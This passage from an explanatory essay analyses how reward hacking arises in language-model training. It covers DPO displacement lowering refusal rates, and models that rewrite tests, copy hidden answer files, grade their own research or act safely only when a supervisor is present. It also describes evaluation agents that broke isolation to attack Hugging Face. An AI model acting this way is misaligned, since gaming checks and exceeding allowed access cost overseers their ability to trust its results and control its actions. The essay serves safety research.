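Razin and colleagues explain this through the vectors that a model uses to turn its internal state into scores for the next word. DPO pushes the state in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's vector. Suppose the preferred word "No" is (1, 0), the rejected word "Never" is (1, 1) and "Yes" is (−1, −0.5). DPO then pushes the state along (0, −1), and a small step in that direction lowers the score of "Never", leaves that of "No" unchanged and raises that of "Yes". The step doesn't favour a negative answer because the subtraction cancels the negative meaning that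 "No" and "Never" share.

They also tested the effect on safety training. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT each wrote two answers to every unsafe request in a standard test set, and an automatic judge labelled which answers were refusals. They then used DPO to train each model to prefer refusals. But on the training prompts, Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates also fell on held-out prompts.

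For more than 70% of the prompts, both stored answers were refusals, so the models were learning to prefer one refusal to another. Training only on pairs of refusals lowered the refusal rate, but so did training only on pairs in which neither answer was a refusal. Similarity between the two answers seems to matter more than whether either is safe.

Razin and colleagues developed a measure of this similarity based on the models' internal states. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the most distinct answers prevented the fall and raised the refusal rate. Adding an ordinary supervised loss on the preferred answers also prevented the fall but raised the refusal rate less.

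In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) made a stronger theoretical claim, using a reference model that gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each and a third answer zero. A policy that gives these answers probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 achieves the lowest possible DPO loss, because it never gives the second answer, which is the rejected one. RLHF's ideal policy would keep the third answer at zero, because its formula multiplies the reference model's probability by a factor that depends on the reward.

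Their example shows that DPO's loss permits the bad policy, but it doesn't show that gradient descent would reach it. If the policy had a separate logit for each answer and the two compared answers started out equally likely, a rare third answer would only get rarer. Xu and colleagues also trained a small neural network on eight prompts with eight possible answers each, where DPO did raise the probability of one unjudged answer, from 0.11 to 0.23. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO, IPO and SLiC moved probability to unseen sequences in a toy problem with only one comparison.

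More recent work mostly confirms the effect but shows that it depends on conditions. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that observed DPO pushing both answers' probabilities towards zero, and proposes replacing the KL divergence with other measures of distance from the reference model. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) points out that two policies can improve equally on DPO's objective while redistributing the remaining probability in very different ways. It proposes gating the gradients to stabilize training.

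*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that one gradient step on one pair made the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and barely changed unrelated answers. The preferred answers became less likely only when the researchers trained on many pairs, whose gradients affected answers with related meanings. This doesn't contradict the result from Razin and colleagues, who trained for many steps on a single prompt and chose some pairs of very similar words. When the pairs are full answers with clearly different meanings, the preferred answers may become less likely only after training on many interacting pairs.

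A lower probability for the preferred answer isn't always a problem either. Rafailov and colleagues found that summaries at first improved as the preferred answers became less likely. A summary can be good without matching the preferred one in the dataset, so some of the lost probability may have gone to answers that were as good or better.

### Fresh samples

Offline DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, while online DPO makes new ones during training. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the current policy writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers become the preferred and rejected answers for the next update.

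This would quickly expose the drift in the three-answer example. Once the absent answer has a probability of 0.36, it appears in a group of four samples 83% of the time. If the reward model gives it the lowest score in the group, the update lowers its probability. But if the reward model overrates it, the answer becomes the preferred one and training reinforces it. Fresh samples therefore reduce the danger from answers that nobody judged, but they let the policy exploit the reward model's errors, as in RLHF.

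Scoring new answers throughout training is expensive, so developers often compromise. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), the policy generated a batch of answers before training began, and developers can combine such a batch with older data. This helps the pairs match the policy's habits at the start, but no one judges the answers that become common later. In Razin's safety experiment, the models wrote the pairs themselves just before training, and refusal rates still fell.

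Iterative DPO lies between offline and online DPO because it trains on one batch of preference pairs, then uses the updated policy to generate the next batch. Xu and colleagues compared it with offline DPO and PPO on Llama-2-7B. They fine-tuned the model on general instructions, trained it to put safety before helpfulness, and scored its answers with separate evaluation models. The table also includes versions that were first fine-tuned further on safe answers.

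| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| Offline DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| Offline DPO after extra fine-tuning | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Iterative DPO, first round | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO after extra fine-tuning | 99.6% | 4.47 |

Iterative DPO made the model much safer than offline DPO did, but its answers were less helpful than PPO's. The two DPO methods differed in more than the freshness of their samples, because iterative DPO also used a learned reward model to label the new pairs. Offline DPO also reached a 95.8% safety rate when Xu and colleagues removed pairs in which both answers were safe or both unsafe, although helpfulness fell to −2.86. This agrees with Razin's finding that pairs with two answers of the same type cause much of the problem.

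Fresh samples helped less in programming. Before preference training, a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama solved 15.2% of competition problems. After offline DPO it solved none and often wrote meaningless code. It solved 3.2% with iterative DPO and 22.4% with PPO. The labels for the answers came from test cases, so a poor reward model can't be the main reason DPO failed on this task.

*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) cites several studies in which online methods often beat offline ones, but argues that offline methods are still worth exploring. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) says developers like DPO partly because its loss works regardless of which model wrote the answers. It also notes that DPO has no theoretical guarantee of how much lowering the loss will raise the expected reward.

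### What the optimiser found in each case

The phrase "the optimiser found it" is accurate for some of these methods and misleading for others.

| Method and flaw | How training or selection reached it | Did the optimiser find it? |
|---|---|---|
| A reward model learns a shortcut | Derivatives on stored comparisons | Yes |
| RLHF makes a policy exploit the shortcut | The policy samples it and the update reinforces it | It found the shortcut, but the policy found the exploiting answer |
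| Best-of-n returns an exploit | The model samples it and the program selects it | No, since nothing updates the model |
| Offline DPO teaches the policy a shortcut | Derivatives on stored pairs | Yes |
| Offline DPO makes an unjudged answer common | A side effect of updates on other answers | It caused the drift, but the loss did not favour that answer |
| Online DPO reinforces an overrated answer | The policy samples it and the reward model prefers it | No, the policy found it |

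Online DPO can also cause drift between one set of samples and the next, so the last row covers only exploits that the reward model favours.

Whether drift under offline DPO counts as a workaround depends on which behaviour we mean. A workaround has to lower the loss. Llama began to comply with unsafe requests for which both answers in the training data were refusals, but complying did not lower the loss on those prompts. The loss on them would have been the same if that probability had gone to a third kind of refusal. Compliance was an unwanted side effect, and the optimiser did not find it in the sense of moving towards a lower loss.

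The whole change in probabilities is better described as a workaround. Developers who collect preferences usually want the policy to give good answers more often. The loss measures only whether the preferred answer has gained relative to the rejected one, so a policy can achieve a low loss by making both less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls further. The policy then hasn't done the intended task, and gradient descent can produce this result without any sampling. On this view, the workaround is lowering both probabilities, while what the model says instead depends on its starting probabilities and shared parameters.

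Offline DPO can make an answer common as an unrewarded side effect. If developers then use reinforcement learning and the new reward model scores that answer too highly, the side effect can become a rewarded exploit.

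## How a language model comes to try an exploit

Reinforcement learning, online DPO and best-of-n sampling can favour an exploit only after the model has produced it. In reinforcement learning textbooks, agents usually produce new behaviour by sometimes acting at random. A language model also acts partly at random, because it samples each token, but it has habits from earlier training, can reason about how its work will be scored, and can try several approaches within one long episode. These habits and abilities make some exploits far more likely than random search would, and they let a model find an exploit without any change to its parameters.

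### Chance, habit and reasoning

Epsilon-greedy, a standard textbook method, makes an agent take the action it rates highest most of the time and a random action in, say, 5% of steps. In those steps, every action is equally likely, whether useful or not.

The nearest equivalent in a language model is the random draw of each token. The model gives every candidate for the next token a score, zᵢ, and the sampling program picks token i with a probability proportional to exp(zᵢ/T), where T is the temperature. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 99% and 1% at a temperature of 1. The unlikely token's probability rises to about 9% at a temperature of 2 and falls to about 0.01% at 0.5. At 0, the program always picks the likelier token.

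A language model samples its tokens at random, but earlier training determines their probabilities. From the start, Wu and Tang's models often tried to rewrite the tests, while Lyu's unseeded policy hardly ever produced a known exploit. Both sampled at random, so the difference came from their learned tendencies and the tasks.

Random draws also rarely produce a long, coherent departure from those habits. Suppose an unusual route takes ten moves, each with a probability of 10%. If the draws are independent, the whole route appears once in 10 billion episodes. But suppose that once in 100 episodes the model writes in its reasoning that it will try the unusual route, and then follows this plan with a probability of 90% at each move. The route now appears about once in 290 episodes, because the written plan makes each of the ten moves likely.

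Çağatan and Zhao (2026) ran into this difficulty in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, where they used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models to navigate small text-based grid worlds. The models settled on poor strategies, so the researchers added an entropy bonus, which encourages a model to spread its probability over more tokens. A small bonus left the strategies unchanged, and one ten times as large made the output incoherent. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that the bonus varies individual tokens, whereas the models needed to commit to a different route for many moves. They report only these two sizes, so one in between might have worked better.

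A model can also direct its search by reasoning about how it will be scored. OpenAI notes that several frontier models, at checkpoints saved during training, reason explicitly about what the grader will reward, without special prompting. It calls a model reward-seeking if it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The definition covers models that value the grader's approval for its own sake and models that seek approval to protect some other objective.

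A model's reasoning can lead it to an exploit without treating the exploit as cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with tools and natural opportunities for shortcuts. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain entries in a 50 MB log. It listed the files in its workspace, found a file of precomputed answers that the instructions had not mentioned, and copied the answers. This took two tool calls instead of about eight. Among models whose reasoning was visible, 72% of exploits came with an explicit rationale. The typical rationales that Thaman quotes present the shortcut as a sensible way to save time.

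### Early exploits that look accidental

Despite that figure, models may not usually find exploits by thinking of them first. A study by EleutherAI suggests that when exploits are still rare, many arise by accident.

The study used about 1,200 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Each problem had a validator (a program that checks solutions) with one deliberate flaw. A second validator without the flaw showed whether a solution that passed the first was correct. Every prompt contained a hint with enough information to carry out the exploit. EleutherAI wrote in its earlier post that it tried to make such hints look like specifications, logs or error messages.

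The group used supervised fine-tuning to train GPT-OSS-20b on examples of 14 exploit types, then tested its checkpoints on ten other types. Because this was not reinforcement learning, no exploit earned a reward, and the examples themselves made exploits more common. To see how the model arrived at its exploits, the group searched its reasoning for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass".

| Checkpoint | Exploits examined | Share with no such word | Median position of the first such word |
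|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 75% | 98.9% of the way through |
| 15 | 56 | 62.5% | 74.0% |
| 44 | 192 | 16.7% | 41.0% |

Checkpoint 6 had three exploits out of four, too few to mean much by themselves. But the fall from 35 of 56 at checkpoint 15 to 32 of 192 at checkpoint 44 is too large to be chance. EleutherAI says the early exploits look accidental and the later ones look deliberate.

The hints may explain how a model can exploit a validator by accident. At the first checkpoint, about 10,000 attempts produced two exploits. In one, the validator skipped its tests if the program contained a particular phrase, and in the other, the validator passed the expected answer to any function that accepted certain extra arguments. A model that read the hint as an odd but genuine specification might write either program to comply with it.

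A keyword search can also miss deliberate reasoning. None of the rationales that Thaman quotes as typical contains "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass", even when the model is planning to invent its results. EleutherAI's count probably includes some exploits that the model reached by reasoning in more neutral language.

Another part of the study supports the idea that early exploits arose by accident. EleutherAI wanted to estimate how likely exploits were while they were still too rare to count. It fine-tuned a second copy of the model, the donor, to write exploits without reasoning. It then let the donor reason and had the studied model continue from the first words of that reasoning. When an exploit followed, EleutherAI weighted it by the studied model's probability of writing those first words, divided by the donor's. Developers can use the same correction when they train on another model's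 rollouts.

At the first checkpoint, the model exploited the validator 18.6% of the time when given an opening of 100 words from the donor's reasoning, and about 0.03% of the time without one. So it could already carry out many of the exploits but rarely began the reasoning that led to them. The weighted estimates at the first three checkpoints were about 600 to 100,000 times too low, partly because the openings represented only exploits that began with reasoning about exploits, and most early exploits seem to have begun some other way. The donor could also have missed the most likely wordings of deliberate reasoning, which would lower the estimates too.

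The trend in these estimates was more useful than their size. Over the first few checkpoints, the trend separated six exploit types that later exceeded a 10% rate from ten cases that did not. But eight of those ten came from training on data without exploits, which made the task much easier than predicting the outcome of a reinforcement learning run.

Four of the more complicated exploit types did not appear in the first three checkpoints measured. Their combined rate was 0.1% at checkpoint 25, 4% at checkpoint 44 and 33% at checkpoint 76. If the model had trained only on other types, it must have learned something general about looking for exploits. But the post is inconsistent about the training data. It says that the model trained on the 14 training types, but its technical details list the 611 test problems instead. If the technical details are right, these exploits were not new to the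 model.

In a reinforcement learning run started from the first checkpoint, accidental exploits would probably appear first. At a rate of 0.03%, with 256 rollouts per step, one would occur about every 13 steps, and the update would reinforce whatever ordinary reasoning had led to it. Deliberate exploits might take over later if they succeeded more often, but EleutherAI's experiment can't show whether this happens.

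Something similar happened in one of Çağatan and Zhao's grid worlds, where the agent must reach a goal on an island without stepping into the water. Reaching the goal and entering the water both end the episode, and the smaller models seem to have mistaken water for the goal. The agent loses a point for each step, so entering the water quickly scored better than wandering about, and GRPO reinforced it until it became the models' standard response. Reaching the goal would have scored much higher, so the reward was not strictly at fault.

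### Exploits without parameter updates

If a model finds an exploit while its parameters are fixed, gradient descent cannot have found it at that moment. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) added a simulated file system to a collection of text games and planted exploits in it. In Wordle, where a player guesses a secret word, one file contained the answer. The program recorded every time a model read that file, so the researchers did not need a judge to decide whether the model had cheated.

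Five models played ten games of Wordle in a row and could remember the earlier ones. Two never read the file. The other three, gpt-5-codex, claude-sonnet-4.6 and gemini-3.1-pro, often needed several games to discover it, but after reading it once, they almost always read it again. This pattern, in which an exploit appears, succeeds and becomes frequent, resembles what a policy gradient does over many training steps. Here, though, the memory was in the text the model could see, and it disappeared when the trajectory ended.

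Roth and colleagues call hacking "addictive" because a model was much more likely to hack if it had done so earlier in the trajectory. That comparison overstates the effect of the first hack. If a model hacked in every game of half its trajectories and in no game of the other half, the rate would be 50% overall and 100% after an earlier hack, even though the first hack had no effect. The delay before many first hacks suggests that something did change during play. A model that knows where the file is can also repeat the exploit more easily, which could explain the later hacks without an acquired preference for hacking.

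The group also varied the difficulty of three games, for instance by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle. Most models hacked more as the games got harder. Thaman made honest solutions harder while leaving the shortcuts unchanged, and found the same pattern. o3's exploit rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6%, and none of the 13 models hacked less.

Exploits also did better on hard problems in Lyu and Deng's training experiments, and the size of the advantage explained much of this. A model with fixed parameters has no advantages or updates, so difficulty must also affect what it tries. In reinforcement learning, hard problems can therefore make a model propose more exploits and make each successful one produce a larger update.

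Models with fixed weights also respond to instructions, which an update rule cannot do. When Roth and colleagues explicitly forbade hacking, all five models hacked less, though the rate did not fall to zero. Threatening to replace a model if it lost had little effect, though Claude and Gemini hacked less.

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave agents less artificial work in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*. Seventeen models attempted 38 research tasks, with one session per task of up to 40 turns or an hour. The instructions set a score to reach and neither suggested nor forbade hacking. The researchers counted 105 spontaneous hacks, and every model hacked at least three tasks. They ran the agents at a temperature of 0, so random choice among tokens can have contributed very little to the hacking.

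Whether agents hacked depended more on the kind of task than on the model. They hacked in 30.5% of sessions on open-ended research, where they controlled much of the evaluation, but in only 2.9% of sessions that required a specific piece of software. In one task, every model that took part built its own evaluation and graded itself. When every model uses the same exploit, the task has probably made it obvious, so models need little searching to find it.

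Huang and colleagues looked for the point at which hacking began in 57 of the sessions and could identify it in 51. The median onset was 71% of the way through the session. They linked 27 of these onsets to something the agent had observed, such as exposed test labels, and 24 to its own reasoning. We would expect late onsets if agents turned to exploits after honest attempts had failed. But agents also tend to evaluate their work near the end of a research project, so many of the opportunities to hack may have come late.

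In July 2026, this kind of search led agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Two of the investigators work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

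Some of the agents' beliefs about the scorer were wrong. The agents acted on predictions of what it would do, whereas a policy gradient can respond only to scores it has actually given. They also shared what they learned, so one agent's discovery could change what hundreds of others tried during the same evaluation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a discovery in one rollout affects other rollouts only through an update to the model.

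### The training behind the searcher

A good argument for saying that the optimiser found these exploits is that training produced the model's parameters, even though they were fixed during the episode. On this view, gradient descent found a model that is good at finding exploits, so it is partly responsible for the ones the model finds.

Thaman's benchmark compares two models that DeepSeek built on the same pretrained base. DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained further mainly on supervised examples, exploited flaws in 0.6% of evaluations (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%). DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base, did so in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). The gap appeared in all four task families.

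Chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large, but reinforcement learning may not be the whole cause. Thaman calls the comparison observational because DeepSeek's entire post-training differed between the two models. Thaman did not test the base model, so we can't tell whether reinforcement learning made R1-Zero more inclined to exploit flaws or supervised examples made V3 less so. Either would mean that training affected the model's exploration, but only the first would support the usual view that reinforcement learning makes models more inclined to exploit flaws.

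Comparisons within other companies point the same way. OpenAI's GPT-4o had an exploit rate of 0.9%, while its reasoning models ranged from 6.8% for o1 to 11.8% for o3. These models differ in many ways besides their training, including ability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 exploited nothing on the standard tasks, although Thaman says their training also included reinforcement learning. What the training rewarded and what else it involved probably matter more than whether it included reinforcement learning.

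Çağatan and Zhao's grid worlds provide better causal evidence, because the researchers tested the same models before and after training. In one world, the agent can reach its goal by a short path through a penalised tile or by a longer detour. The reward includes the penalty only when a supervisor is present, but a hidden safety score always includes it. In another, a boat is supposed to complete laps of a track, but it can keep earning points by moving back and forth over one arrow.

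Before training, the models scored badly on both reward and safety, without the gap between the two that appeared later. After GRPO, they took the short path and went back and forth over the arrow. In the supervisor world, the reward ended about 15 points above the safety score in the 14-billion-parameter model and in two of three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model. The researchers argue that the models were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy immediately, and that training locked them into it before they had tried the safe one.

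Several changes to the training failed to stop the policy from settling on the shortcut. A version of GRPO that compares individual actions made no difference, as we would expect if none of the samples contained the safe route. A prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the shortcut but did not prevent it. Each update made the policy more likely to sample the shortcut again and less likely to sample anything else, so earlier updates shaped later exploration.

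But sampling the safe behaviour might not have been enough. When the supervisor is absent, the short path earns more reward, so a policy gradient would reinforce it even if half the rollouts took the detour. In the boat race, the back-and-forth strategy earned about 22 points after training. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model that Çağatan and Zhao tested without further training, earned about 24 by completing laps. If the episodes were of similar length, the two strategies earned reward at nearly the same rate. Which one a model learned could then depend on its habits, and the lack of exploration would matter mainly because the reward was flawed.

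The reply is therefore right that training helps determine whether a model searches for exploits and how well, but training need not have found each exploit the model later uses. Roth's answer file, for example, was part of a test environment. Unless the models had seen something very similar before, they could not have learned in training that this file held the answer. Training could have given them the habit of inspecting files, which is useful in honest work and does not depend on whether reward itself had become their goal, but they still had to discover what this file contained.

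The reply is much stronger if the model is repeating a trick that earned reward during training. A model that has often hard-coded the expected outputs of visible tests may do the same on a new problem with hardly any search. In that case, the model discovered the trick earlier, in a training rollout, and gradient descent preserved it. Telling a repeated trick from a new one requires knowledge of the training environments, which outsiders rarely have for commercial models.

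### Engineers who keep the best runs

Engineers also carry out a search outside the training run, by trying different learning rates, reward formulas, prompts and sets of problems and keeping the models that score well. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of research on evaluation and safety, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) treat both selection and optimisation as processes that can expose a gap between a measure and what it is supposed to measure.

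An engineer who does 20 training runs and keeps the highest-scoring model is doing best-of-n sampling with whole models instead of answers. Suppose each run has a 5% chance of producing a model that has learned an exploit, and that the exploit lifts its test score above that of every honest model. The engineer then has a 64% chance of keeping a model that uses the exploit.

In this example, the policy still produced the exploit, and gradient descent made it common within a run. The engineer only made the exploit more likely to survive. But selection between runs can also produce a workaround that no run rewarded. For example, suppose the training reward comes from a test suite and doesn't depend on the length of the model's explanations. Engineers then compare the finished models using an AI judge that always prefers longer explanations. Average length varies between runs by chance, with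 a standard deviation of 5%. If the engineers do ten runs, keep the winner and start the next ten from it, each round makes the explanations about 7.7% longer. After ten rounds, they are about twice as long.

No reward during training favoured longer answers, and no model had to reason about the judge. Length varied by accident between runs, and the engineers created the workaround by repeatedly choosing the winning models, even if none of them noticed that those models wrote more. This process is closer to natural selection than a policy gradient is, because it selects among different whole sets of parameters.

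Mao's large gain from random rewards on meaningless questions came from the best of 32 runs. The researchers picked that run afterwards, using information about accuracy that was not available during training.

Engineers also select the environments, and they often drop problems that a model never solves, because a group of attempts that all fail contributes nothing to a GRPO update. If an exploit makes an impossible problem look solved, the problem may stay in the training set and keep rewarding the exploit. The filter that let o4-mini's cheats into Khalifa's fine-tuning data had a similar effect.

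People who design environments can also remove exploits. Thaman compared the benchmark's ordinary environments with versions that restricted file access, protected the scoring programs and checked each step. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks the models completed barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Completion rates alone would therefore have given an engineer almost no reason to prefer either version.

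A high score combined with poor work is not enough to identify which search produced it. Ulurmak and Kurban similarly say that classifying a measurement failure requires evidence of the mechanism as well as the symptom. The evidence for whether engineers' selection produced a workaround is in the runs they discarded. If the workaround is as common in those runs as in the ones they kept, choosing the best run did not create it. If it is rare in the discarded runs and common in the kept ones, selection is at least partly responsible, and choosing a run at random would have made the workaround less likely.
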